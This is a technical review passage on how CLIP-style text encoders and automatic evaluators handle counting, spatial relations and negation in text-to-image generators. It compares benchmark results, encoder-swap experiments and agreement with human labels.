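Whether the models lost the information is less clear. Training left both image encoders unchanged, so the later layers received the same visual features as before, but it replaced the "Yes" probability with a new, randomly initialized output layer. When Su and colleagues instead trained the "Yes" probability itself on the preferences, Qwen3-2B retained most of its visual skill, though it predicted preferences about two points less accurately. Part of the lost skill may therefore be due to the new output layer.

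The caption test may also be unfair to reward models, because a bias towards one caption can decide the result but has no effect on best-of-n selection. Preference training does not correct such a bias. Each preference pair has one prompt and two images, so the training loss depends only on r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c), and adding a term b(c) to the reward that depends only on the caption would not change the loss.

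With two images and two captions, as in Winoground, this problem has a simple solution. If s is the model's score, one can ask whether

s(I₁, c₁) + s(I₂, c₂) > s(I₁, c₂) + s(I₂, c₁)

where I₁ matches c₁ and I₂ matches c₂. Anything that depends only on the image or only on the caption appears on both sides and cancels. Thrush and colleagues used a different remedy. One of their scores fixes the caption and varies the image, as best-of-n selection does, and counts a set as correct only if the model picks the right image for both captions. None of the models they tested, CLIP included, did much better than chance on Winoground, so CLIP's trouble with composition is not just an artefact of comparing captions.

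### Position and number in more detail

The original What'sUp test is harder than Su and colleagues' version because the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Kamath and colleagues report accuracies of 31.0% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 26.1% for CLIP ViT-L/14. Chance is 25%, and people scored 100%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL both use the text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14.

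Kamath and colleagues recoloured objects in some of the photographs and had four CLIP-type models choose among captions with different colours. All four models chose correctly every time, so the four-way format does not explain their errors on position. The researchers then looked for regularities in the image vectors. If position had a consistent direction, subtracting the vector for a mug under a table from the vector for a mug on it, then adding the vector for a bowl under the table, should give something close to the vector for a bowl on the table. This worked for 9% of such combinations, compared with 61% when colour changed instead of position.

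In the first table, CLIP's counting score is 57.8% on CV-Bench but 82.6% on CountBench. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), which introduced CountBench, used nine captions per image, identical except for the number, which ran from "two" to "ten". CLIP ViT-B/32 gave the highest score to the caption with the right number for 31.67% of images, compared with 11% by chance. A reproduction, *CountCLIP* (2024), got 27.5%.

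A high two-way score and a low nine-way score would be compatible even if the CLIP versions were the same, which they probably aren't. If the foils in the two-way test were spread evenly over the eight wrong numbers, a true caption that won 82.6% of its comparisons would still lose to 1.4 of the eight foils on average, so it would often fail to come first. CLIP can roughly estimate quantity. Its nine-way answers were off by 1.53 on average, while random guesses would be off by almost 3. That accuracy helps to reject "nine" for an image of three dogs but is much less useful for rejecting "four". An evaluator faces the harder kind of case when a generator draws four apples for "five apples".

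CountBench may also overstate CLIP's ability to count. Its images come from LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train OpenCLIP models, so some versions of CLIP may have been trained on these images with their true captions. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* notes that images with higher counts are more often simple flat arrangements of objects than real scenes, and that CLIP often responds to a numeral written in the image. For example, a search for "nine hearts" returned an image with eleven hearts and a "9" in it.

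### Negation

Su and colleagues' suite does not cover negation, but Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on it in *Know "No" Better*. They used CelebA, a set of face photographs with labels for 40 attributes. For each attribute, CLIP ViT-L/14 chose between a caption that affirmed it and one that denied it, for example that the person was or was not wearing glasses. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faces with and without the attribute, was 60.8%. The same model picks the correct category from the 1,000 in ImageNet 73.4% of the time.

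*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse problem on a larger test, NegBench. CLIP-type models had to choose the correct caption for each image from four that differed in what they said was present or absent. The best score was 39%, where chance is 25%, and larger or newer models of the same kind did no better. On images from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption said that something was present, but only 3% of the time, far below chance, when it said that something was absent. The models often chose a caption that denied the presence of an object that was plainly in the image.

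CLIP is somewhat sensitive to the word "no". *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) reports 68.6% accuracy on 505 images for which both captions name the same object and only one denies that it is there. Naming an object in the image probably raises the score a lot, while "no" lowers it a little. If both captions name the same object, the first effect cancels out and "no" can determine which caption scores higher. In NegBench the captions can name different objects, and the first effect dominates.

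For the prompt "a street with no cars", such an evaluator would tend to favour images with cars. Tests that fix the caption and vary the image give some support for this. Park and colleagues paired each negated description with two regions of a photograph, both showing the same kind of object, and CLIP ViT-L/14 chose the right region 57.3% of the time. When Alhamoud and colleagues added a statement about an absent object to ordinary image searches, three standard CLIP models ranked the right image in the top five less often, by about 7 to 8 percentage points.

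Replacing CLIP with a vision-language judge may not remove the problem. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on 7,379 two-choice questions. The models did substantially worse on negated questions than on the originals. As the models got larger, accuracy first fell and then rose.

### Causes in the training objective and the data

CLIP is trained to match captions to images, and a model can do this well while ignoring word order. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed this with two standard image-search datasets by shuffling the words of the captions or cutting each image into pieces and rearranging them. Most models still found the right match almost as often as before. Yuksekgonul and colleagues infer that contrastive training does little to teach a model which object is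 on which side of another. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, similarly found that when searching a video collection, shuffling the words of a shortened query changed CLIP's results less than shortening the query had.

Captions that could train a model to make these distinctions are also rare. Park and colleagues found a negation in 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M, and many of those had nothing to do with what the image showed (one picture of ribs had the caption "You will NOT fail with this technique"). Kamath and colleagues found common spatial prepositions in 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, where "left" could mean the viewer's left or the subject's. The CountBench filter kept only images in which a detector's count matched the number in the caption. This left more than 158,000 images for "two" and about 100 for "ten", because people tend to write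 "many" or "a group of" when there are more than about six.

At those rates, a CLIP batch of 32,768 pairs would contain about 230 captions with a negation and 66 with a spatial preposition. Few if any would share a batch with a caption describing the same objects in a different arrangement. CLIP is therefore trained on few such captions, and it can usually match them to their images without using the negation or preposition.

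*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* tested the two causes separately by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32. For an image vector v, a true caption t and a copy t′ with the wrong number, the added loss was

−log [ exp(v · t) / (exp(v · t) + exp(v · t′)) ]

which falls only if the model prefers the right number. On the nine-way test, further training on ordinary data gave 32.94%. Adding images with verified counts but keeping the usual loss gave 44.26%, and the new loss with unverified captions gave 49.81%. The two together gave 75.93%. Both causes matter, then, and nothing in CLIP's design prevents it from telling most small numbers apart.

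Training data can also help with negation. Park and colleagues fine-tuned only the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, using 229,000 pairs that included accurate negations. The model's score on a test of whether an object is present or absent rose from 66.9% to 79.6%. The image encoder did not change, so its vectors must already have held some of the information needed for the test. Other researchers have put repaired encoders like these into generators.

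Errors about position have proved harder to fix. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned models on captions with prepositions and on false captions with the preposition switched, and saw no dramatic improvement. NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues made by training CLIP on captions with the words rearranged, scored 34.4% on the four-way What'sUp test, compared with 31.0% for the original CLIP. These results fit Kang and colleagues' argument that the geometry of CLIP's vectors is a limit, although a failed attempt at training is weak evidence that no training would work.

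The first Stable Diffusion also learned from subsets of LAION-2B, so it would have had few captions to learn position from, whichever text encoder it used.

### From photographs to generated images

Most of these tests use real photographs. Generated images can contain errors that photographs don't, such as two apples that merge into one or a cup that is partly inside a plate, so an evaluator's accuracy on photographs may not hold for them. For one part of NegBench, Alhamoud and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of images with Stable Diffusion, one with a given object and one without it, and used a detector to confirm the difference. Negated queries lowered search scores far more on these images than on photographs, by 23 points for NegCLIP. But the images in each pair were also designed to match closely, so the larger drop may not be due to the images being synthetic.

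Su and colleagues tested their preference-trained Qwen3-2B on pairs of images generated from the same prompt. People had labelled which image in each pair fitted the prompt better. The model chose correctly in 67.1% of the pairs about position and 66.1% of those about number. Su and colleagues made their new reward model by adding caption pairs, based mostly on photographs and rendered scenes, to the training data, and it scored 75.0% in both categories. Skill at telling captions apart therefore seems to transfer at least partly to judging generated images.

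A low score does not prove that the encoder has lost the information, as Koishigarina and colleagues showed for colour. These tests also involve no generator, so they measure an evaluator's blindness but not the error correlation phi. If an evaluator is completely blind on a class of prompts, the blindness rate m is 1 and the undetected failure rate equals the generator's failure rate g, so phi does not matter. If PickScore is as blind to position in generated images as its 50.6% on What'sUp suggests, it would miss nearly all of a generator's position errors, whether or not the two shared an encoder.

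## Whether the text encoder causes the generator's failures

A text encoder that represents number, position and negation poorly could explain why generators draw them wrongly. The generator may also have had too few suitable images in training, or its denoising network may be unable to use what the encoder provides. If the encoder is the cause, a generator with a better one should stop failing on prompts where a CLIP-based evaluator can't detect the errors. It will keep failing on those prompts, still undetected by the evaluator, if the cause is the training images.

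To test whether the text encoder causes a generator's failures, some researchers predict the failures from the encoder alone, and others replace the encoder to see whether the failures go away.

### Predicting failures with MultiMon

MultiMon, the search system of Tong and colleagues, starts from a collection of sentences, either captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs, or sentences from SNLI, a dataset about logical inference. It compares every sentence with every other and keeps the 150 pairs with the highest cosine similarity in CLIP's text space, provided DistilRoBERTa, a language model trained on text alone, gives each pair a similarity below 0.7. This condition removes paraphrases, which should have similar vectors. The search generates no images, so it takes little enough computation to run on a large collection.

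A language model then reads the pairs and describes the kinds of difference that CLIP misses. GPT-4 found 14 patterns across the two collections, Claude 1.3 found 11 and GPT-3.5 found 8. Besides negation, number and spatial relations, GPT-4's list includes quantifiers ("a few" against "many") and who does what to whom. The choice of collection matters, since only SNLI revealed the problem with number. To test whether the models were just repeating published criticism of CLIP, Tong and colleagues also asked them for patterns without showing any pairs. The models then produced only 2 of the 14.

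GPT-4 then wrote 82 new pairs for each pattern to fit its description. Tong and colleagues counted a new pair as a success if its CLIP similarity was above 0.88. For 12 of the 14 patterns, at least half of the new pairs succeeded, and for seven, at least three-quarters did. When the models had written the descriptions without seeing any pairs, only 29.3% of the new pairs succeeded on average.

To test whether generators fail as well as the encoder, Tong and colleagues took 100 pairs of captions from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline that worked the same way but started from random pairs. For each pair, they picked one of four generators at random (Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, SDXL or Midjourney 5.1) and made an image for each caption. Without knowing which system a pair came from, two of the paper's authors looked at each image beside both captions and chose the caption it matched, or neither.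 A pair failed if at least one of its images did not match its own caption. MultiMon's pairs failed 80% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the baseline's.

A pair fails if either image does, so the failure rates for single images are lower. If errors within a pair were independent, the single-image rates would be about 55% and 11%.

A figure near 80% is also roughly what the identical-vector argument predicts. Suppose that a generator cannot tell two captions apart, that no image fits both, and that a fraction p of its images fit one of them. At most 1 − p fit the other, so the chance that both images are right is at most

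p(1 − p) ≤ 25%

and at least 75% of such pairs fail. The captions in the experiment did not have identical vectors, but the share of failing pairs rose fairly steadily with CLIP similarity and was 65% around the 0.88 cut-off.

High CLIP similarity and generator failure could still have a common cause. The baseline's pairs describe ordinary scenes, such as "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall", while MultiMon's pairs describe exact numbers, missing objects and particular arrangements. If web captions rarely mention such things, CLIP and the generator would both learn them badly, each from its own training data, and CLIP similarity would predict the generator's failures without causing them. A stricter baseline would have used pairs about number and absence that CLIP can distinguish.

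### The same prompts on generators without CLIP

Testing a generator with a different encoder can help show whether CLIP's text encoder causes the failures. Tong and colleagues took 27 prompts from the figures in the first version of their paper and tried them on DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and on DALL-E 3, which uses an encoder that OpenAI has not disclosed. The failure rates were 70.8% for DeepFloyd and 69.3% for DALL-E 3. If CLIP's text encoder had been the main cause, both rates should have been much lower.

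The rates cannot show whether leaving out CLIP helped a little, because there is no baseline. The 27 prompts were in the figures because at least one generator had already failed on them, so new images from the same generators would probably have failed less often than the figures suggest. The sample is also small, and chance alone could move a rate of 70% by about 17 points in either direction. The test does show that most of these prompts can fail without CLIP. Tong and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data of different encoders may have the same gaps.

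Tong and colleagues also repeated the search with T5 in place of CLIP. It found eight patterns, and new pairs written to fit them succeeded 77.3% of the time on average. The paper describes two of these patterns, ambiguous pronouns and differences in time, as specific to T5, although its list for CLIP also includes differences in time. In the examples shown for these two patterns, DeepFloyd failed but SDXL did not. This is some evidence that the encoder matters, because SDXL would probably have failed too if the prompts were simply hard to draw. But the paper shows only a few such examples and gives no failure rates for them.

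### Drawing from a CLIP image vector

DALL-E 2 shows more directly what CLIP passes on, because part of it turns a CLIP image vector into a picture. Ramesh and colleagues, who call the design unCLIP, encoded pictures of two objects with CLIP and had the generator redraw them from the resulting vectors. The new pictures often swapped the objects' colours or got their relative sizes wrong. A weak text encoder cannot explain these errors, because the test starts from an image instead of a prompt. The full system also did worse than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator with its own text encoder, on prompts such as "a red cube on top of a blue cube".

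Ramesh and colleagues suggested that CLIP's vectors do not explicitly link an attribute to its object, but Koishigarina and colleagues later read each object's colour from CLIP's image vector. If the colours could also be read from the vectors of the pictures that DALL-E 2 redrew, the vectors contained the information and the generator failed to use it. Either way, the redrawing test is weak evidence about Stable Diffusion, which doesn't take in CLIP image vectors.

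### Testing text encoders for position

For most generators, the relevant question is what the token vectors contain. In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers, known as probes, on captions such as "a book is on top of a cup". Given the vector for "book" or "cup", a probe had to predict whether that object was at the top or the bottom. They trained the probes on 170 nouns and ran the final test on 30 others.

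With T5-small, the smallest T5 model, the probes were right 93–97% of the time on the new nouns. With a much larger T5, they were right more than 99% of the time. With CLIP, they were right only about 74–75% of the time, regardless of the size of CLIP or the probe, and did no better on the nouns they had been trained on. Chang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's text encoder does not provide consistent signals about position.

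But an accuracy so close to 75% has a simpler explanation. Each CLIP token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the vector for "book" in "a book is on top of a cup" cannot depend on "on top of", and a probe given that vector can be right only half the time. The vector for "cup" comes after the relation and could record it perfectly. If the probes were right half the time on the first noun and always on the second, their average accuracy would be exactly 75%. T5's encoder doesn't have this limit because each token receives information from the whole sentence. The result is therefore compatible with CLIP recording the relation almost perfectly in its later tokens.

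A generator could still have trouble because, when cross-attention links a region of the image to the token "book", the region receives a vector with no information about where the book belongs. The denoising network has to get that information from a later token and connect it with the right object. Chang and colleagues similarly write that CLIP may leave more of the processing to the rest of the generator.

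They also tested this by training small diffusion models to draw two icons, one above the other, using either T5-small or CLIP ViT-B/16 as the text encoder and keeping all other settings the same. The models with CLIP learned more slowly and consistently scored lower. Since only the encoder differed, it must have caused the gap in this setting, though a generator trained on millions of varied images might overcome the disadvantage.

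Even with a good encoder, the generators sometimes failed. In their main experiments, all with T5-small, Chang and colleagues varied which icons appeared in which position during training, then tested the models on new combinations. When every icon appeared equally often at the top and at the bottom, the models got every new combination right. When some icons never appeared in one of the positions, accuracy never reached 100%, and with small sets of icons it stayed below 50%. The probes could tell top from bottom almost perfectly using T5-small's vectors, so the training images must have caused these failures.

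Similar experiments with photographs of household objects, placed to the left or right of each other, gave worse results. Accuracy on new combinations ranged from 10% to 49%, depending on how evenly the training images covered the two positions. Chang and colleagues sorted one set of outputs by type of error and found that 42% had the right two objects in the wrong order and 14% were correct.

Ordinary photographs are much less balanced than these training sets. Captioned photographs in the Flickr30K collection scored 36% on a measure that is 100% when every object appears equally often at the top and the bottom. For example, plates are usually under food and hats on heads. A generator trained on such images may draw the usual arrangement even if its encoder represents the requested one perfectly.

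Chang and colleagues found by accident that generators can also fail because the denoising network lacks explicit information about where each part of the image is. Their first models failed until they added this information, which they note that most open-source diffusion code leaves out, and every model they compared got worse when they removed it again. Transformer-based generators normally include it, which may be one reason why those that Spingarn and colleagues tested could handle relations with little help from the text encoder.

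### Retraining a generator with an encoder that counts

The other way to look for the cause is to repair the encoder and see whether the images improve. For counting, the best experiment is in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*. The paper fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 to prefer captions with the right number, then trained two versions of Imagen, which normally uses T5-XXL. One version used the ordinary CLIP text encoder and the other used the fine-tuned one. The paper generated 12 images for each prompt and checked whether each contained the requested number of objects.

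| Prompts | Ordinary CLIP | Counting-aware CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| DrawBench counting prompts, up to five objects | 24.1% | 40.4% |
| Ten kinds of object, "two" to "six" | 34.3% | 68.8% |
| Ten kinds of object, "two" to "ten" | 20.0% | 50.2% |

The last two rows overlap, and subtracting one from the other gives the accuracy for seven to ten objects, which rose from about 2% to about 27%. The relative gain is largest where there were the fewest fine-tuning images. The counting set had about 37,000 images for each number from two to six, but only about 7,000 for "seven" and 1,500 for "ten".

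If both versions of Imagen were trained on the same images, this is strong evidence that the encoder had been limiting the generator. To learn much more about number from those images, the generator would have needed only a text vector that changed clearly and regularly between "four" and "five". However, the paper's introduction describes the improved generator as incorporating the counting training set as well as the new encoder, while the section on the experiment mentions only the change of encoder. If only the improved version was trained on the counting set, part of the gain came from captions with verified counts.

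Even with the better encoder, about half the images in the larger set had the wrong number of objects. Measuring the improvement required counting the objects directly. Ordinary CLIP has trouble telling one number from the next, so its scores would probably have reflected little of the improvement.

The Imagen paper's earlier comparison of CLIP with T5-XXL is weaker evidence about the cause than the counting experiment, which changes one skill of one encoder. T5-XXL is far larger than CLIP's text encoder and was trained on different text, so any of several differences could explain why the raters preferred it.

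### Swapping the encoder in a finished generator

Training a large generator is expensive, so the experiments on negation put a new text encoder into a generator that was already trained. Tong and colleagues had doubted that repairing CLIP would be enough, because most generators would need retraining on the new vectors. This is less of a problem if the new vectors stay close to the old ones. They probably did in NegationCLIP, the version of CLIP that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on accurate negations, because its text vectors had to remain compatible with the unchanged image encoder. Park and colleagues put its text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL with no further training.

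Cai, Thomason and Rostami (2025), in *TNG-CLIP*, did the same with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and their own encoder, which learns from negated captions that a program writes as training runs. For a photograph of a dog with a ball, the program might take the word "boy" from the caption of a similar photograph and add that no boy is around. Both groups also tried CoN-CLIP, an earlier version of CLIP fine-tuned for negation. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested NegationCLIP again in Stable Diffusion 1.5, as part of a benchmark of negated attributes and relations.

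The table gives the share of images that each judge accepted, with the original encoder and with the new one.

| Generator | New encoder | Prompts | Judge | Original | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NegationCLIP | Park and colleagues' 107 | mPLUG | 29.5% | 44.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CoN-CLIP | Park and colleagues' 107 | mPLUG | 29.5% | 24.3% |
| SDXL | NegationCLIP | Park and colleagues' 107 | mPLUG | 30.8% | 42.1% |
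| Stable Diffusion | NegationCLIP | LMD Negation, 10 | Object detector | 20% | 94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | TNG-CLIP | NEG-TTOI, 2,000 | GPT-4o | 32.6% | 45.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CoN-CLIP | NEG-TTOI, 2,000 | GPT-4o | 32.6% | 28.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | NegationCLIP | NegT2IBench, 4,800 | Detectors and geometry | 14.5% | 14.9% |

The NegationCLIP encoder raises accuracy by 74 percentage points on one set of prompts, 15 on another and 0.4 on a third. The generators are slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion and can hardly account for such a range, but the prompts and the judges differ much more.

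### What the prompts require

The ten LMD prompts all have the form "a realistic photo of a scene without [object]", and an image passes if a detector doesn't find the object, whatever else the image shows. An encoder can therefore do well by weakening whatever word follows "without". The generator needs no new ability, because it can already draw a scene from a prompt that doesn't mention the object.

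The 107 prompts, which ChatGPT wrote for Park and colleagues, are harder. They include "a man not wearing a hat", "a dog not running" and "a not white cat", and the image has to show the subject as well. Some prompts still failed with NegationCLIP, such as "a city without buildings" and "a museum without exhibits". Park and colleagues suggest that such scenes may be rare in the generator's training data.

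It matters a lot whether the test checks for the things that should be present. Cai and colleagues broke down their Stable Diffusion 1.5 results this way. CLIP ViT-B/32 produces vectors of the wrong length for this generator, so they added a small adapter network for encoders of that size.

| Text encoder | Wanted content present | Unwanted content absent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP ViT-L/14 | 80.9% | 42.0% | 32.6% |
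| TNG-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.8% | 63.1% | 45.7% |
| CoN-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.3% | 72.5% | 28.4% |
| Original CLIP ViT-B/32 with adapter | 45.7% | 67.3% | 28.3% |
| TNG-CLIP ViT-B/32 with adapter | 63.7% | 68.5% | 41.7% |

The generator leaves out unwanted objects more often with CoN-CLIP than with the other two ViT-L/14 encoders, but more than half of the CoN-CLIP images lack the wanted content. A test that checked only for unwanted objects would have ranked CoN-CLIP first.

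The original ViT-B/32 had no training on negation, yet with it the generator left out the unwanted content 67.3% of the time, compared with 42.0% with the encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally uses. The adapter imitates the normal encoder imperfectly, and the generator apparently loses objects of every kind, including those it should leave out. An encoder that fits the generator poorly can therefore score well on this measure without understanding negation.

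TNG-CLIP's gain is harder to explain this way. With the ViT-L/14 version, unwanted content was absent 21 points more often, while wanted content appeared only 5 points less often. NegationCLIP also seems to have done little general damage to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model's score on TIFA, a broad test of how well images match their prompts, went from 0.786 to 0.790. SDXL's TIFA score fell from 0.849 to 0.802. Park and colleagues replaced both of SDXL's text encoders, which may have worsened the fit between the encoders and the rest of the model.

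Park and colleagues trace CoN-CLIP's weakness to its training data. CoN-CLIP's makers wrote the negated captions first and then looked for similar images, so a caption might not be true of its image. NegationCLIP's captions started from the image. A language model suggested an object likely to be in the scene. Once a vision-language model confirmed that the object wasn't there, the language model added to the caption that it was absent.

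### Why the retest found almost no gain

NegationCLIP had less training on the kinds of negation that NegT2IBench mostly tests. About 147,000 of its 229,000 training pairs concern absent objects. The rest come from questions about photographs where the answer is "no", which also cover actions and attributes. NegT2IBench prompts negate a colour, a material or a relation, as in "a non-red cup" or a backpack that is "not above" a parking meter. Every object named in the prompt has to appear, so leaving objects out does not help.

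The overall score also measures the effect poorly because it includes prompts with no negation and prompts with up to four conditions, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 fails most of these for other reasons. With the original encoder, it succeeded on 36.1% of prompts with a single positive condition and 7.3% of those with two. The fairest comparison is on prompts with a single negated condition, where accuracy was 44.1% with the original encoder and 44.3% with NegationCLIP. Elfatairy and colleagues estimate chance variation for such a subset at about 2 points either way, so a gain as large as the one on the 107 prompts would have been obvious.

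The two runs also differed in guidance scale, which was 9.0 with the original encoder and 7.5 with NegationCLIP. A lower scale weakens the prompt's influence on the image, so it may have hidden part of any benefit from NegationCLIP. Elfatairy and colleagues therefore call the comparison suggestive and do not treat it as a causal test of the encoder.

They also conclude that a text encoder that represents "not red" differently from "red" helps only if the generator can act on the difference. Swapping the encoder doesn't change what the generator learned from the old encoder's vectors. NegationCLIP probably moves the vector for "a street with no cars" towards that of an empty street, which the generator can already draw. The vector for "a non-red cup" has no such obvious place to move, because the cup could be any other colour. A generator trained with the new encoder could learn what the new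 vector means, as Imagen presumably did with the counting-aware CLIP.

### Whether the judges could have produced the difference

mPLUG, the small vision-language model that judged the images for the 107 prompts, answered one question about each image's subject and one about the negated content. It does not look reliable, since its agreement with human labels on NegT2IBench's images was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

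An unreliable judge distorts the size of a gain, but does not easily create one. Let a be the true share of correct images, s the chance that the judge accepts a correct image, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The score it reports is

sa + f(1 − a)

and the reported difference between two generators with true accuracies a₁ and a₂ is

(s − f)(a₂ − a₁)

as long as s and f are the same for both. Because s − f cannot exceed 1, the judge's errors shrink the difference. NegationCLIP's true gain on the 107 prompts would then be larger than 15 points. The argument fails if the judge treats the two sets of images differently. For example, if the new encoder produced plainer images and mPLUG was more likely to accept plain images whether or not they were correct, some of the gain would be false. Human labels for the same images would settle the matter.

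GPT-4o, the judge for TNG-CLIP, also wrote the 2,000 test prompts and the templates the program used to compose TNG-CLIP's training captions. The wording of the test may therefore resemble TNG-CLIP's training more closely than it resembles the other encoders' training, although this would not affect the comparison between CoN-CLIP and the original CLIP.

### Negation in generators with newer encoders

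CLIP's text encoder is probably not the main reason why image generators ignore "no", because generators that encode prompts with a language model do not seem to do much better. Qwen-Image, whose text features reportedly come from Qwen2.5-VL, succeeded on 67.5% of NegT2IBench's prompts with one positive condition and 35.2% of those with one negated condition. Nine of the eleven systems that Elfatairy and colleagues tested did worse on the negated condition. The two exceptions were the versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, probably because they were so poor at the positive condition. A generator that rarely manages to draw what a prompt mentions will often satisfy a negated condition by chance, even if it ignores the "not".

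In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness using about 152,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair has a negated prompt and its positive counterpart, such as "an unlit lamp" and "a lit lamp". Their index is detectors' average confidence that the concept is in the positive prompt's image, minus their average confidence that it is in the negated prompt's image. With perfect detectors, a generator that always drew the concept when asked and never when the prompt ruled it out would score 1. FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored at most 0.038. The closed systems GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09.

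These scores probably exaggerate the failure. The detectors' average confidence was about 0.64 even when the prompt had asked for the concept, so a perfect generator might score well below 1. One of the three detectors is CLIP ViT-L/14, whose text encoder is also one of Stable Diffusion 3.5's. To reduce the risk of shared errors, Gautam and colleagues never use negations in the text they give the detectors. For "an unlit lamp", they measure each detector's confidence that the image shows a lit lamp and take the median of the three scores.

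The newer generators differ from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in their training data, size and denoising networks as well as their encoders, so neither benchmark isolates the encoder's effect. A language model's vectors very likely distinguish "a red cup" from "a non-red cup". But if a generator's training captions mostly name what is in the image, its denoising network has been trained on few vectors for what is absent, whichever encoder produced them. Elfatairy and colleagues therefore expect training generators on captions with negations to help more than changing the encoder. None of these studies retrained a generator with a negation-aware encoder, which would be the closest equivalent of the counting experiment.

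## Automatic evaluators compared with human labels on generated images

Photographs with known content can show what an evaluator fails to detect, but they don't contain the mistakes that generators make. Testing whether an evaluator detects those mistakes requires people to judge whether generated images fit their prompts.

The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of images on which the evaluator and the people give the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. If people accept 95% of a generator's images, an evaluator that accepts every image agrees with them 95% of the time and never detects an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

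κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the raw agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the evaluator and the human labelers each accept an image. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the evaluator that accepts everything.

### GenEval when it was new

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 short prompts for six tasks: one object, two objects, two to four objects of one kind, an object of a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects with different colours. Mask2Former, a detector trained on labelled MS-COCO photographs, finds the objects in each image, and a program counts them or compares their coordinates. To check colour, the program cuts out the object, fills the background with grey, and uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to pick the colour caption that best matches the object.

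Five people labelled each of 1,200 images. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd's IF-XL made 400 each, and the rest were web images that a CLIP search found for the prompts. GenEval agreed with the labels 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. A CLIP score agreed with the labels 80% of the time, after Ghosh and colleagues chose the version of CLIP that agreed best with people and set the best pass mark for each task.

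GenEval did better than the CLIP score by three points overall and by 22 points on counting. The CLIP score did slightly better on single objects and colours, which raised its average.

### How GenEval drifted from human judgment

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. They collected three human labels for each image, 23,226 in total, and used the majority label.

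| Generator | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of the human scores for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points below them for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. That generator ranks third by GenEval score and first by human score.

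Most of these errors are rejections of correct images. GenEval rejected about 25% of Gemini's images and people rejected about 7%, so people must have accepted at least 70% of the images that GenEval rejected. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar pattern for its own method of generating images. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 correct, including 29 of the 41 that had failed on colour. That audit covered only rejected images, so it doesn't measure how many incorrect images GenEval accepted.

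Part of the cause is that newer images look different from the MS-COCO photographs the detector learned from. Those photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them, and the detector missed a dining table that Bagel had drawn. GenEval's rules also cause errors. If a suitcase is under a table, the two objects overlap so much that GenEval would probably reject the image. Both problems can occur even if the detector and the generator have nothing in common. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) still uses GenEval with the original detector.

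Vision-language judges can also drift from human judgments as image generators change. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each model's scores matched human judgments well for generators older than that model and less well for newer ones. Their own method, Soft-TIFA, drifted less. It uses one question for each object, attribute, count and relation in the prompt, then takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the judge assigns to the correct answers. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, Soft-TIFA scored a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore.

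A method can rank images well and still give scores that are too high. Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6% on GenEval 2's prompts, but people accepted 31.0% of the images. The averaging explains some of this gap. If the judge gives four requirements a probability of 1 and the fifth a probability of 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.63, although the image is probably wrong. Using Qwen3-VL doesn't seem to have given Qwen-Image an advantage, since its score was 7 points too high, compared with 13.6 for Gemini.

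### How NegT2IBench checks an image

NegT2IBench, which Elfatairy and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether generators can omit an attribute or relation that the prompt rules out. Its prompts cover colour, material and four kinds of relation: direction, distance, relative size and depth. Each prompt has up to two positive statements and up to two negated ones, which allows eight combinations. Each category has 100 prompts per combination.

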